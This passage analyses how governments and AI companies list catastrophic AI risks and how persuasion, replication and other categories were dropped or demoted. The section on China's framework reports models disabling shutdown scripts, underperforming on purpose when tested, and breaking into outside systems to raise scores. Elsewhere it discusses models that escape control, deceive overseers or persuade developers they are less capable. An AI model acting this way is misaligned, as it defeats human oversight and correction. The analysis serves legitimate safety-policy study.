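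The government can also act against a model without a published risk category. In June 2026 it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before letting them return. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between the president's advisers.

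### Countries test together, but mostly on narrower questions

The institutes also have an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have included Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network has dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes have also done, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

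The network's first joint exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, performance in several languages and its tendency to make things up when summarising a text. Another, in 2025, tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, assist with fraud or carry out cyberattacks, again in several languages. The exercises were partly meant to check whether different countries could run the same test and get comparable results. Neither tested for biological weapons or loss of control. One reason may be that weapons tests can involve information that governments are reluctant to share with ten partners.

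More recently, the network has worked on methods for measuring AI. Its members published a list of key practices and open questions, and met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice.

Britain and the United States jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the one success shows that the model can attack small, poorly defended networks but is little evidence of how it would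 perform against well-defended ones.

### The European Union names manipulation

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to meet those duties. Everyone who signs its safety chapter must assess four risks:

- CBRN: a model makes it easier to carry out an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or makes an attack or accident worse.
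- Cyber offence: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Loss of control: humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Harmful manipulation: a model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

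Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. The first three correspond to the short list, except that the code treats self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models as possible sources of loss of control. Most companies that cover automated AI research treat it as a separate category.

Unlike most companies' lists, the code includes manipulation, but it defines it more narrowly than the British institute's work on human influence does. The definition would cover a campaign that used personalised messages to mislead millions of voters, but probably not a chatbot that made one lonely user dependent on it, unless this happened to a great many people as part of a strategic effort.

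The code names the dangers but lets each company set its own risk tiers. As METR quotes it, each identified risk must have at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI names manipulation as a risk but sets no tiers for it, which seems to conflict with this requirement. The code binds only companies that sign it. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act, but it can propose another way of doing so.

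Discrimination is not one of the four. The AI Act deals with it mainly through separate rules for AI used in fields such as hiring and credit.

### California counts bodies and dollars

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by how the model brings it about. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The model must also materially contribute in one of three ways:

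1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The 50-person threshold, which OpenAI's legal document also uses, is fairly low, but the conditions on how the harm happens are stricter than they look. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to shut down a hospital network, supervises every step, and 60 patients die. The cyberattack clause would probably not apply because humans were directing the model, but it would apply if an agent carried out the same attack by itself. OpenAI's threshold for hacking doesn't depend on whether humans direct the model, because it is based on what the model can do.

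No clause covers persuasion. Fraud that a model committed by itself could count, since theft includes theft by deception, but only if it took more than $1 billion in a single incident. A persuasion campaign that swung an election would not count, because it would not injure anyone or destroy property.

California's law also leaves out automated AI research, although half of the twelve company frameworks include it. Losing control of a model would meet one of the law's three conditions, but a company could speed up its research tenfold without meeting any of them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists automated AI research among the problems California still has to address, because a system that fully automated it could set off an intelligence explosion.

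The law leaves the testing to companies. They must describe how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but they choose the thresholds themselves. Singer and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify" and argue that California needs to strengthen its capacity to verify, by building up independent evaluation and making sure that the government learns of serious incidents.

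New York followed with the RAISE Act. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come through a CBRN weapon or through a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Neither version made persuasion a category. Illinois has since adopted a similar approach, according to Singer and colleagues, so California's choice of dangers is becoming the default among states that have legislated.

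### China lists far more

China's main public list is National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which a national standards committee wrote under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. It is guidance, not law. It sorts risks by where they come from:

- Inherent risks are flaws in the technology itself, such as invented answers, bias, leaked personal data, poisoned training data and insecure chips.
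- Application risks arise when people use AI or misuse it. They include agents that exceed their permissions, robots that injure people, and cyberattacks.
- Derivative risks are effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, up to AI escaping human control.

The Chinese framework can spread a danger that Western companies put in one category across several. It treats a model that deceives its testers or resists being switched off as an inherent flaw, an agent that starts a cyberattack by itself as an application risk, and AI beyond human control as a derivative risk. It describes cases in which models disabled the script meant to shut them down, performed worse on purpose when they recognised a test, or broke into outside systems to improve their scores. The preface also warns about AI that improves itself recursively. The Chinese committee has much the same concerns about autonomy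 as Anthropic and OpenAI.

The earlier edition, from 2025, warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The new edition also covers manipulation, for example when people grow emotionally dependent on care or companion robots. The framework includes the risk that "certain countries" will use export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software, which no Western company lists.

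The list is so long that it is hard to tell which risks the committee considers most urgent. The framework does provide for grading risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Capability thresholds leave out that last factor, so this grading could flag a mediocre model that a hundred million people rely on.

A second Chinese list looks more like a company's. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks, and sets "red lines" at intolerable levels of danger, with "yellow lines" as early warnings. Misuse includes biological, chemical and cyber threats, as well as large-scale persuasion and manipulation.

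The laboratory also published tests in 2025 covering seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, automated AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. An update in February 2026 concentrated on five of the areas, keeping persuasion but leaving out biology and chemistry, which is nearly the opposite of what most American companies have done.

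### Where governments go further than companies, and where they stop short

In the table, "tests" means a body has published results, and "named" means only that the danger is on its list. The last row gives METR's count of company frameworks in December 2025, before Anthropic and Google revised theirs.

| Body or document | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Autonomy or loss of control | Persuasion or manipulation | Wider harm to society |
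|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests | Tests | Tests | Tests | Named, and monitored |
| CAISI | Named | Tests | Not named | Tests of Chinese propaganda, in 2025 | Not named |
| White House benchmark | Not named | Named, with classified tests | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| EU code | Named | Named | Named | Named | Not one of the four |
| California's SB 53 | Named | Named, if the model acts without oversight | Named | Not named | Not named |
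| China's Framework 3.0 | Named in the 2025 edition | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Tests | Tests | Tests | Tests | Named |
| Company frameworks, out of 12 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2, for discrimination |

Governments outside the United States cover more than the companies do, mainly on manipulation and on harm that builds up across society. The United States covers less than the leading companies on autonomy, at least in the remit it gave CAISI, and California does not name automated research. Cyberattack is the only danger in the table that all the bodies name.

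Lists with legal force also tend to be shorter. Britain's institute and the Chinese committee can include labour markets or emotional dependence because nobody has to withhold a model over those risks. Nor does anyone have to withhold a model because of the second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which experts wrote with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries. Its eight risks include labour markets and human autonomy, although it dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage from the previous year's edition. A law has to specify what a company must do and when it has failed, which is easier with a weapon or a death toll than with a gradual loss of trust. The EU is the main exception because its list includes manipulation. CAISI doesn't fit the pattern either, since its list is short but it has no power to enforce it.

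## How did the lists come to agree?

The short list took shape in about a year. In May 2023, 21 researchers published a longer list of dangerous abilities. By May 2024, a White House agreement, an executive order, two international summits and three company frameworks had reduced it to roughly its present form. Many people worked on more than one of these documents. The agreement among the lists would be strong evidence if each group had assessed the dangers independently, but much weaker if companies copied one another or dropped whatever was hard to test.

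### From nine abilities to a short list

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed testing AI models for nine dangerous capabilities:

- Cyber-offence: finding security flaws and exploiting them while evading detection.
- Deception: telling believable lies and keeping them up.
- Persuasion and manipulation: changing people's beliefs, or getting them to do things they otherwise would not.
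- Political strategy: planning how to gain and use political influence.
- Weapons acquisition: getting hold of existing weapons or helping to build new ones.
- Long-horizon planning: making plans with many steps and adapting them when something goes wrong.
- AI development: building new AI systems or making existing ones more dangerous.
- Situational awareness: knowing that it is a model, and whether it is in training, under test or in use.
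- Self-proliferation: escaping its developer's systems, earning money and renting computers to run more AI systems.

Ten of the authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. These three companies later published the first frameworks. The other authors came from universities, policy institutes and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, later became METR.

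"Model evaluation for extreme risks" defined extreme harm broadly, to include tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, war between states and "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse". It left out structural risks, which depend heavily on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces. Testing a model reveals less about those risks, and this was one reason from the start for omitting slow harm to society.

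Testing had already begun for some of the nine dangers. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation, and OpenAI had tested GPT-4's hacking skills and its ability to buy certain chemicals. Google DeepMind was testing manipulation with a game in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word.

In July 2023, seven companies promised the American government that they would test for a different set of dangers. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the use of tools and physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias and discrimination. Persuasion, deception, political strategy and AI development were no longer listed. The companies promised to handle deceptive images and audio mainly by labelling them. The Center for AI Safety's *Leading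 AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, which welcomed the agreement, shortened the list further to "bio, cyber, self-replication, and so on".

Anthropic (2023) published its first framework on September 19. It named two sources of catastrophe: misuse, with CBRN weapons and cyberattacks as the examples, and "autonomy and replication". The policy excluded societal risks because it covered only large-scale harm that a model causes directly. Anthropic left misinformation and bias to its other safety work. Its testing plans were narrower than its list. Work on biological weapons came first, and the test for autonomy was a set of replication tasks. A model crossed the threshold if it completed half of them.

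A week later, METR, then called ARC Evals, published the general idea behind such policies. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) works through two examples, biological weapons and autonomous replication, and links the second to the "self-replication" in the White House agreement. It mentions misinformation only as something that self-copying systems might spread at scale, and it mentions automated AI research as an extreme case that might justify an indefinite pause in development.

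On October 30, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which put the three categories side by side. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general model that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts with CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Deception had been listed as a separate capability in May, but here it is a way of evading control. The order also lists fraud, discrimination and disinformation as dangers, but outside this definition.

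That same week, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union agreed a statement at Bletchley Park in England. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they express particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and raise the possibility of "unintended issues of control". They also describe disinformation as a risk that AI may amplify.

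OpenAI (2023) brought persuasion back in December with its first framework, which tracked cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI counted deception as part of persuasion, and both self-replication and AI research as part of autonomy, so its four categories covered six of the nine capabilities from May. It grouped them partly because it wanted "a relatively compact set".

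Google DeepMind (2024) followed on May 17 with a framework covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. It made AI research a separate category and left out persuasion, although the company's staff had been testing for manipulation a year earlier. The company was also testing models for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, but treated these only as candidates for the framework. The framework's autonomy threshold concerned people misusing a model that could copy itself, and protection against AI that turns on people was left as a possible later addition.

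Four days later, sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to write their own frameworks. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) refers only to "severe risks" without naming them. Companies had to set thresholds, explain them, and take "emerging best practice" into account. At that point the only detailed frameworks were Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's. In August, METR published a comparison of the three and identified four dangers they shared: biological weapons, cyberattack, autonomous replication and automated AI research. Only one of the frameworks included persuasion, so METR did not count it as a common element.

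| Document | Weapons | Cyberattack | Autonomy | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Any kind | Yes | Self-proliferation and AI development | Yes |
| White House agreement, July 2023 | Biological, chemical, radiological | Yes | Self-replication | No |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | CBRN | Yes | Autonomy and replication | No |
| White House order, October 2023 | CBRN | Yes | Evading human control | No |
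| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Biotechnology | Yes | Issues of control | Disinformation, as a risk AI may amplify |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | CBRN | Yes | Replication and AI research together | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Biological | Yes | Replication and AI research separately | No |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

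### What each explanation predicts

The lists might agree because experts working separately studied the same evidence and reached the same conclusions. If so, we would expect experts who had little contact with each other to name the same dangers, explain them in their own words, and cite evidence rather than each other.

If companies copied their lists, later documents should credit earlier ones, repeat their phrases, and share details that nobody would arrive at independently, such as an arbitrary number.

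The lists may also agree because dangers tend to stay on them if they are severe, measurable before release and familiar to national-security agencies. If so, it matters little who proposed a danger first, and dangers without those features should disappear even from documents written by people who took them seriously.

### How separate were the experts?

Every document in the table that names any dangers includes biological weapons and cyberattack, which is what independent judgement would produce. The case for worrying about biology also came partly from outside the AI companies. METR cited biologists who had argued that language models could remove obstacles that held back past weapons programmes. Google DeepMind said it chose its categories based on its own preliminary analyses.

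But in 2023 the experts had little evidence to read. METR reported in August 2024 that the language models of the time could give detailed advice on biological weapons, but did not help substantially more than a search engine. Two of the studies it cited for this, from RAND and OpenAI, came out in January 2024, after most of the documents in the table. Anthropic acknowledged in its first policy that disagreements about threat models remained. The experts mainly shared an argument about future models. That argument may well be right, but their agreement with it should not be counted as several independent observations.

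They also knew each other's work. Paul Christiano of ARC and Jade Leung of OpenAI were co-authors of the May 2023 paper. METR credits Christiano with much of the thinking behind responsible scaling policies, and Anthropic consulted him and ARC Evals on its replication tests. Leung had helped organise a workshop on testing for dangerous capabilities in February 2023.

Chinese lists should be a better test, since they were written under a different government and mostly in different institutions. The lists from the national standards committee and the Shanghai AI Laboratory match the Western ones on the core dangers.

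The laboratory probably drew on the same literature, which makes its agreement less independent than it looks. Six of the seven areas it tested correspond to capabilities on the May 2023 list, and the seventh, collusion between AI systems, is among the behaviours that Shevlane and colleagues said developers should look for. Chinese participants had also taken part in the international discussion, since China joined the Bletchley Declaration and the Chinese company Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments.

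The standards committee's framework looks more like separate work, because its structure and length differ so much from those of the Western lists. This is only weak evidence of independent judgement, since a list with dozens of entries would probably include weapons and hacking regardless of how important its writers thought they were relative to other dangers.

### What the companies borrowed

The companies are fairly open about borrowing ideas. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the approach and hoped that its own policy would be useful to other companies. OpenAI's first framework recognised organisations that had published responsible scaling policies and encouraged others to do the same. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that its criteria for choosing categories were partly informed by Meta's framework, and that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports paralleled Anthropic's. Google cited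 the British government, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum in the version of its framework published that September.

Some of the wording recurs too. Anthropic's first policy gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as an example of a catastrophe. OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm is nearly the same but also counts grave injuries. The May 2023 paper had used the same dollar figure with a higher death toll. None of these documents gives a basis for the figure, and a company choosing for itself could easily have picked ten billion or a trillion. The shared number is therefore better evidence of copying than a shared fear of pandemics, which many people would have anyway.

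The July 2023 agreement raises concerns about systems that "lower barriers to entry" for designing, acquiring or using weapons, and the October order uses almost the same phrase. Google DeepMind's upper threshold for AI research in 2024 was full automation "at a fraction of human labor costs", a measure that Microsoft also uses.

The reasons for choosing categories overlap as well. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives four features that make a risk suitable for a framework: AI adds to the danger, the harm is severe, there is a credible path to it, and it is sudden or irreversible. Four of OpenAI's five criteria, published two months earlier, match these, and the fifth is that the risk must be measurable. OpenAI belongs to the forum, so the two sets cannot count as separate endorsements.

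Any company can now use ready-made text. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is in the public domain and draws on the EU code and METR's own comparison. Another METR template, *Safety and Security Framework*, offers sample risk tiers that developers can adapt. These templates can't explain much of the existing agreement, because most companies had published their frameworks before METR last updated the draft in August 2025. The August 2024 comparison is a more likely influence. It came out before most of the Seoul signatories had written their frameworks. Because it collected what three companies had in common, anyone who used it as a model would have started from a list that left out persuasion.

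Still, most of the borrowing that companies acknowledge concerns how a framework works, such as its thresholds, reports and criteria. They follow each other less closely when choosing which dangers to include. For example, five months after OpenAI included persuasion in its framework, Google DeepMind left it out of its own. OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025, and a few months later Google added harmful manipulation, even though it cited OpenAI's revised framework.

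### Which dangers spread furthest

The Seoul commitments are a rough natural experiment because they required companies to publish frameworks without specifying any dangers. Of the twelve companies in METR's December 2025 comparison, nine published their frameworks after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The table shows how many of those nine included each danger.

| Danger | Later frameworks that include it, out of 9 |
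|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 8 |
| Cyberattack | 7 |
| Autonomy of any kind | 5 |
| Automated AI research | 3 |
| Persuasion or manipulation | 1 |

The newcomers mostly took up the two dangers that security agencies have dealt with for decades. If they had copied METR's list of common elements whole, automated AI research would appear on their lists about as often as cyberattack. It may also appear less often because some of the nine, such as Cohere, do not compete to build the most capable models and might reasonably doubt that theirs would ever automate AI research. Nine companies are too few to support a firm conclusion.

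The omission of bias is clearer evidence of selection. The July 2023 agreement, which Anthropic had signed and continued to uphold, covered bias alongside biology and hacking. Two months later, Anthropic left bias out of its framework, which was for sudden, direct catastrophes, and explained that bias belonged to other work.

The methods also came from fields that deal with attackers and dangerous materials. Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling pathogens. The Frontier Model Forum describes threat modelling as an adaptation from cybersecurity and national security. It also says that governments generally recognise the risks in the frameworks, whereas culture may shape how people see other AI risks. This comes close to saying that a danger is suitable for the frameworks partly because governments already know it.

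The American government's lists show the effect of familiarity most directly. Executive Order 14110 instructed the Department of Energy to build tests for nuclear, biological and chemical threats, and for threats to critical infrastructure and energy security. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons still reappeared in CAISI's remit that June, but loss of control did not.

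A year later, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the director of the National Security Agency, which carries out cyber operations among other work, the job of deciding which models are good enough at hacking for the new testing framework to cover. Brianna Rosen of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, argued that the decision should also take account of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the acceleration of AI research.

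Autonomy doesn't fit this explanation well. The Frontier Model Forum calls the threats from autonomous AI "entirely novel" and says there is no established way to assess them, yet most frameworks include some form of autonomy. ARC Evals, a small group, had a lot to do with that. It built tests for replication, ran them on GPT-4 and Claude before most companies were thinking about frameworks, and then helped Anthropic turn the idea into a threshold.

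The category has also been less stable than the weapons one. By October 2024, Anthropic (2024) had replaced its replication threshold with one for autonomous AI research. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on that revision, replication remained only in a parenthetical note.

The history of autonomy also shows a problem with treating measurability as a filter. Dangers become measurable when someone builds a test, and people build tests for the dangers they already worry about. In 2023, persuasion was not obviously harder to test than replication, since Google DeepMind had a working game for testing manipulation. The published criteria cannot explain the original choices either. OpenAI did not publish its five until April 2025, sixteen months after its first framework, so they can explain only the changes it made then.

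### How many separate judgements?

The twelve company frameworks reflect far fewer than twelve separate judgements. For biological weapons and cyberattack, the number seems to be about a handful. Biologists, security officials and AI researchers came to worry about these dangers in different ways, and governments were worried about both long before language models existed. The eight later companies that added biological or chemical weapons probably contribute little further evidence, because every example they could consult already included the danger.

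Fewer independent judgements support including autonomy on the lists. The idea spread from the May 2023 paper to the White House agreement and the first frameworks largely through one network of researchers at ARC and the leading companies. Later adopters may have examined the case and agreed with it, but their frameworks rarely give enough reasoning to tell. The agreement on autonomy should therefore count as one or two independent judgements, with some extra weight for the governments that endorsed it. METR points out that the European Union, the United States and 26 other countries signed a statement at Seoul that treated autonomous replication as a severe risk.

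The companies' agreement about what to leave out deserves the least weight. Selection would keep slow or diffuse harms off the lists whether or not they were serious, so their absence is weak evidence of how dangerous anyone thinks they are. A company's departures from the common list are more informative, because it cannot have copied them from its peers. Google made its own judgement when it added manipulation, as did Anthropic when it decided in 2026 to have no cyber threshold.

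## Which categories were dropped or demoted, and on what grounds?

In a document published on April 15, 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk categories, demoted nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and self-replication, and gave its criteria for keeping a danger on the list. Other removals have come with less explanation, so OpenAI's are the easiest to check against the stated reasons.

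### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five of these conditions:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm in this area.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model ends in thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
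- Net new: existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce the outcome at the same scale, for the same cost or in the hands of the same attacker.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI set a high bar for severity so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it left lesser harms to the rest of its safety work. A danger that fails one of the criteria can still become a research category if it has the potential to "cause or contribute to severe harm", which is a much easier test.

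The criteria leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. OpenAI read its first criterion generously here, since a strict reader might object that a harm nobody can predict has no identifiable causal path. Keeping the category was probably still right, because faster AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner.

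### What OpenAI had tracked as persuasion

In its December 2023 framework, OpenAI defined persuasion as the risk of convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them, through fixed content such as an article or through live conversation. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation on a doorstep or a highly polished podcast. OpenAI was largely concerned that a model could produce any content up to its own level of skill at almost no cost, so it graded models by the human persuasion they could match.

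| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI expected to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Match a low-quality article | Very little, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | Match typical human writing, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Significant help for biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and typical scams |
| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | Possibly dramatic effects on elections |
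| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

Under its rules at the time, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored High or lower. So OpenAI could not have released a model that could shift opinion across a whole country until safeguards brought its score down to Medium or lower.

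OpenAI called these thresholds speculative, and the upper ones would have been hard to test. OpenAI did not explain whether a "country-wide change agent" meant a president, a celebrity or an advertising campaign. The category also included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access).

### Why OpenAI removed it

OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not name the criterion they failed, but severity is the most likely one, because OpenAI made the point while discussing its definition of severe harm. A stolen election kills nobody directly and has no obvious monetary cost, so under the 2025 definition it would count only if it led to something like a war or an economic crash.

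Persuasion also fits the last criterion poorly, because opinions usually shift over months and opponents have time to answer. It fits the novelty criterion fairly well, though. OpenAI counts an old harm as new if AI makes it possible at a much lower cost, and low cost was the basis of the 2023 category.

The severity argument justifies dropping the 2023 High level but not the Critical level, which described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest and would be a weapon for controlling states. Such a model could plausibly cause thousands of deaths. OpenAI could have dropped the lower levels and kept Critical, and it gave no reason for thinking that models could never reach that level.

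OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company would handle persuasion through its limits on political uses, its investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The framework itself also cited OpenAI's seat on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry group that develops ways to record where a piece of media came from, and its support for bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

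These measures cover some kinds of persuasion much better than others. A record of origin helps a viewer who wonders whether a video is real, but it does little for someone who knows they are talking to a chatbot and is persuaded anyway. Investigators can find a propaganda campaign that uses thousands of accounts, but only after the model is available, and only if the model runs on servers OpenAI can monitor.

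### The dispute over persuasion

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions the day after the update. It quoted Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher at RAND Europe, alongside critics of the removal of persuasion, but Krishna described the change more than objected to it. Krishna thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators, or for its own rules on how people use its models, and said it remained to be seen how this would work in politics, where AI's persuasive power was "still a contested issue".

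Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that helps people detect manipulated media, called the change a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, argued that OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion could be extremely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or people in authoritarian states. Her objection applies to OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of victims. A chatbot that talks one vulnerable teenager into something terrible has done grave damage but falls below that threshold.

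A more damaging objection is to the criterion that a harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. It is reasonable to leave out harms that people can repair, but people have to want to repair them, and someone whom a model has persuaded doesn't think anything has gone wrong. If a model persuaded enough voters, or the officials responsible for responding, there might be nobody left with both the power and the wish to undo the damage. A model near the Critical level might also persuade its own developers that it was far below that level, so they would want to start measuring well before it got that close.

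This objection is much weaker for the kind of persuasion OpenAI mostly described in 2023. A model as persuasive as a good newspaper columnist leaves many people unpersuaded, including rival politicians and journalists with strong reasons to fight back.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives the best reply, using that difference to support the removal. Its author is somewhat worried about models that manipulate and deceive, but less worried about models that change people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus.

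OpenAI kept some of the more worrying parts under other names. Deception became part of a research category called undermining safeguards, which includes models that deceive the people overseeing them or sabotage their controls. Social engineering became part of long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction. The 2025 framework therefore still covers a model that talks its developers into trusting it. The main danger it dropped is that of a person using a model to influence other people.

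However, the reply doesn't account for some manipulation directed by people. For example, a foreign intelligence agency could use a highly manipulative model to turn an official against their own government. The long-range autonomy category wouldn't cover this because humans would be directing the operation, and the undermining safeguards category wouldn't cover it if the model did only what its users asked. Even for the risks they do cover, neither research category has a binding threshold.

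A safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn gave a more practical defence. The researcher argued that terms of service are a reasonable way to deal with persuasion, because it is difficult to evaluate before release and is more amorphous and ambivalent than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The point about testing is fair, but ambivalence is a weaker reason, because hacking skills also help defenders and OpenAI tracks those.

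By its own criteria, OpenAI had a decent case for no longer tracking persuasion at the lower levels, but a much weaker one for leaving it out of the research categories. Those categories are for dangers that need more threat modelling before anyone can measure them rigorously, which is close to what the anonymous researcher described. A danger qualifies if it could contribute to severe harm, and in 2023 OpenAI thought extreme persuasion could do far more than that.

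Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems were getting closer to posing it. Because OpenAI published the five criteria and the removal together, outsiders can't tell whether the criteria led to the removal or were shaped by it.

### Anthropic's reason was different

Anthropic never had a threshold for persuasion. In the version of its policy that took effect in May 2025, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could pose risks and said it was consulting experts, but it thought the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" for a commitment.

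Anthropic's claim is weaker than OpenAI's, and it would no longer hold if experiments showed how a persuasive model might cause a catastrophe. Even strong evidence that models can swing elections would not undermine OpenAI's reason, as long as its definition of severe harm counts only deaths, injuries and economic damage.

Anthropic also had a separate list, containing cyber operations, where it could put a danger it did not yet understand. Persuasion looks like a natural second entry, but the policy doesn't explain why Anthropic left it off.

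### Nuclear weapons, self-replication and bias

OpenAI demoted nuclear and radiological weapons mainly because it could not fully study the nuclear danger outside a classified setting. This reason concerns who should do the testing more than how bad the harm would be. OpenAI expected nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones and prioritized them in its research. It continued to test whether its models refused high-risk questions about building weapons, and it planned to consult American national-security officials about assessing the danger.

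The case is weaker for radiological weapons. A "dirty bomb" spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, and needs neither a secret warhead design nor the fissile material that makes nuclear weapons hard to build. OpenAI explained only that its nuclear work also informs its work on radiological threats.

Self-replication was demoted further. In 2023 OpenAI had a single category for model autonomy. A model reached the Critical level in that category if it could survive and copy itself profitably in the wild with minimal human instruction, escape from OpenAI's systems despite the security then in place, or conduct AI research entirely by itself. If safeguards could not bring a model below Critical, OpenAI would have to stop developing it.

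OpenAI's 2025 framework split this category up. Self-improvement became a tracked category, while autonomous replication and long-range autonomy became research categories. OpenAI thought the threat models for those two were "not yet sufficiently mature" for the scrutiny that tracked categories receive. Britain's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for replication, the same year, so a lack of tests doesn't fully explain replication's demotion.

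The change would matter most if a model learned to replicate itself. The potential response in the 2025 framework is to make replication a tracked category. OpenAI would then still have to set the thresholds and safeguards when it already had a model that could copy itself, whereas in 2023 it had set the threshold in advance.

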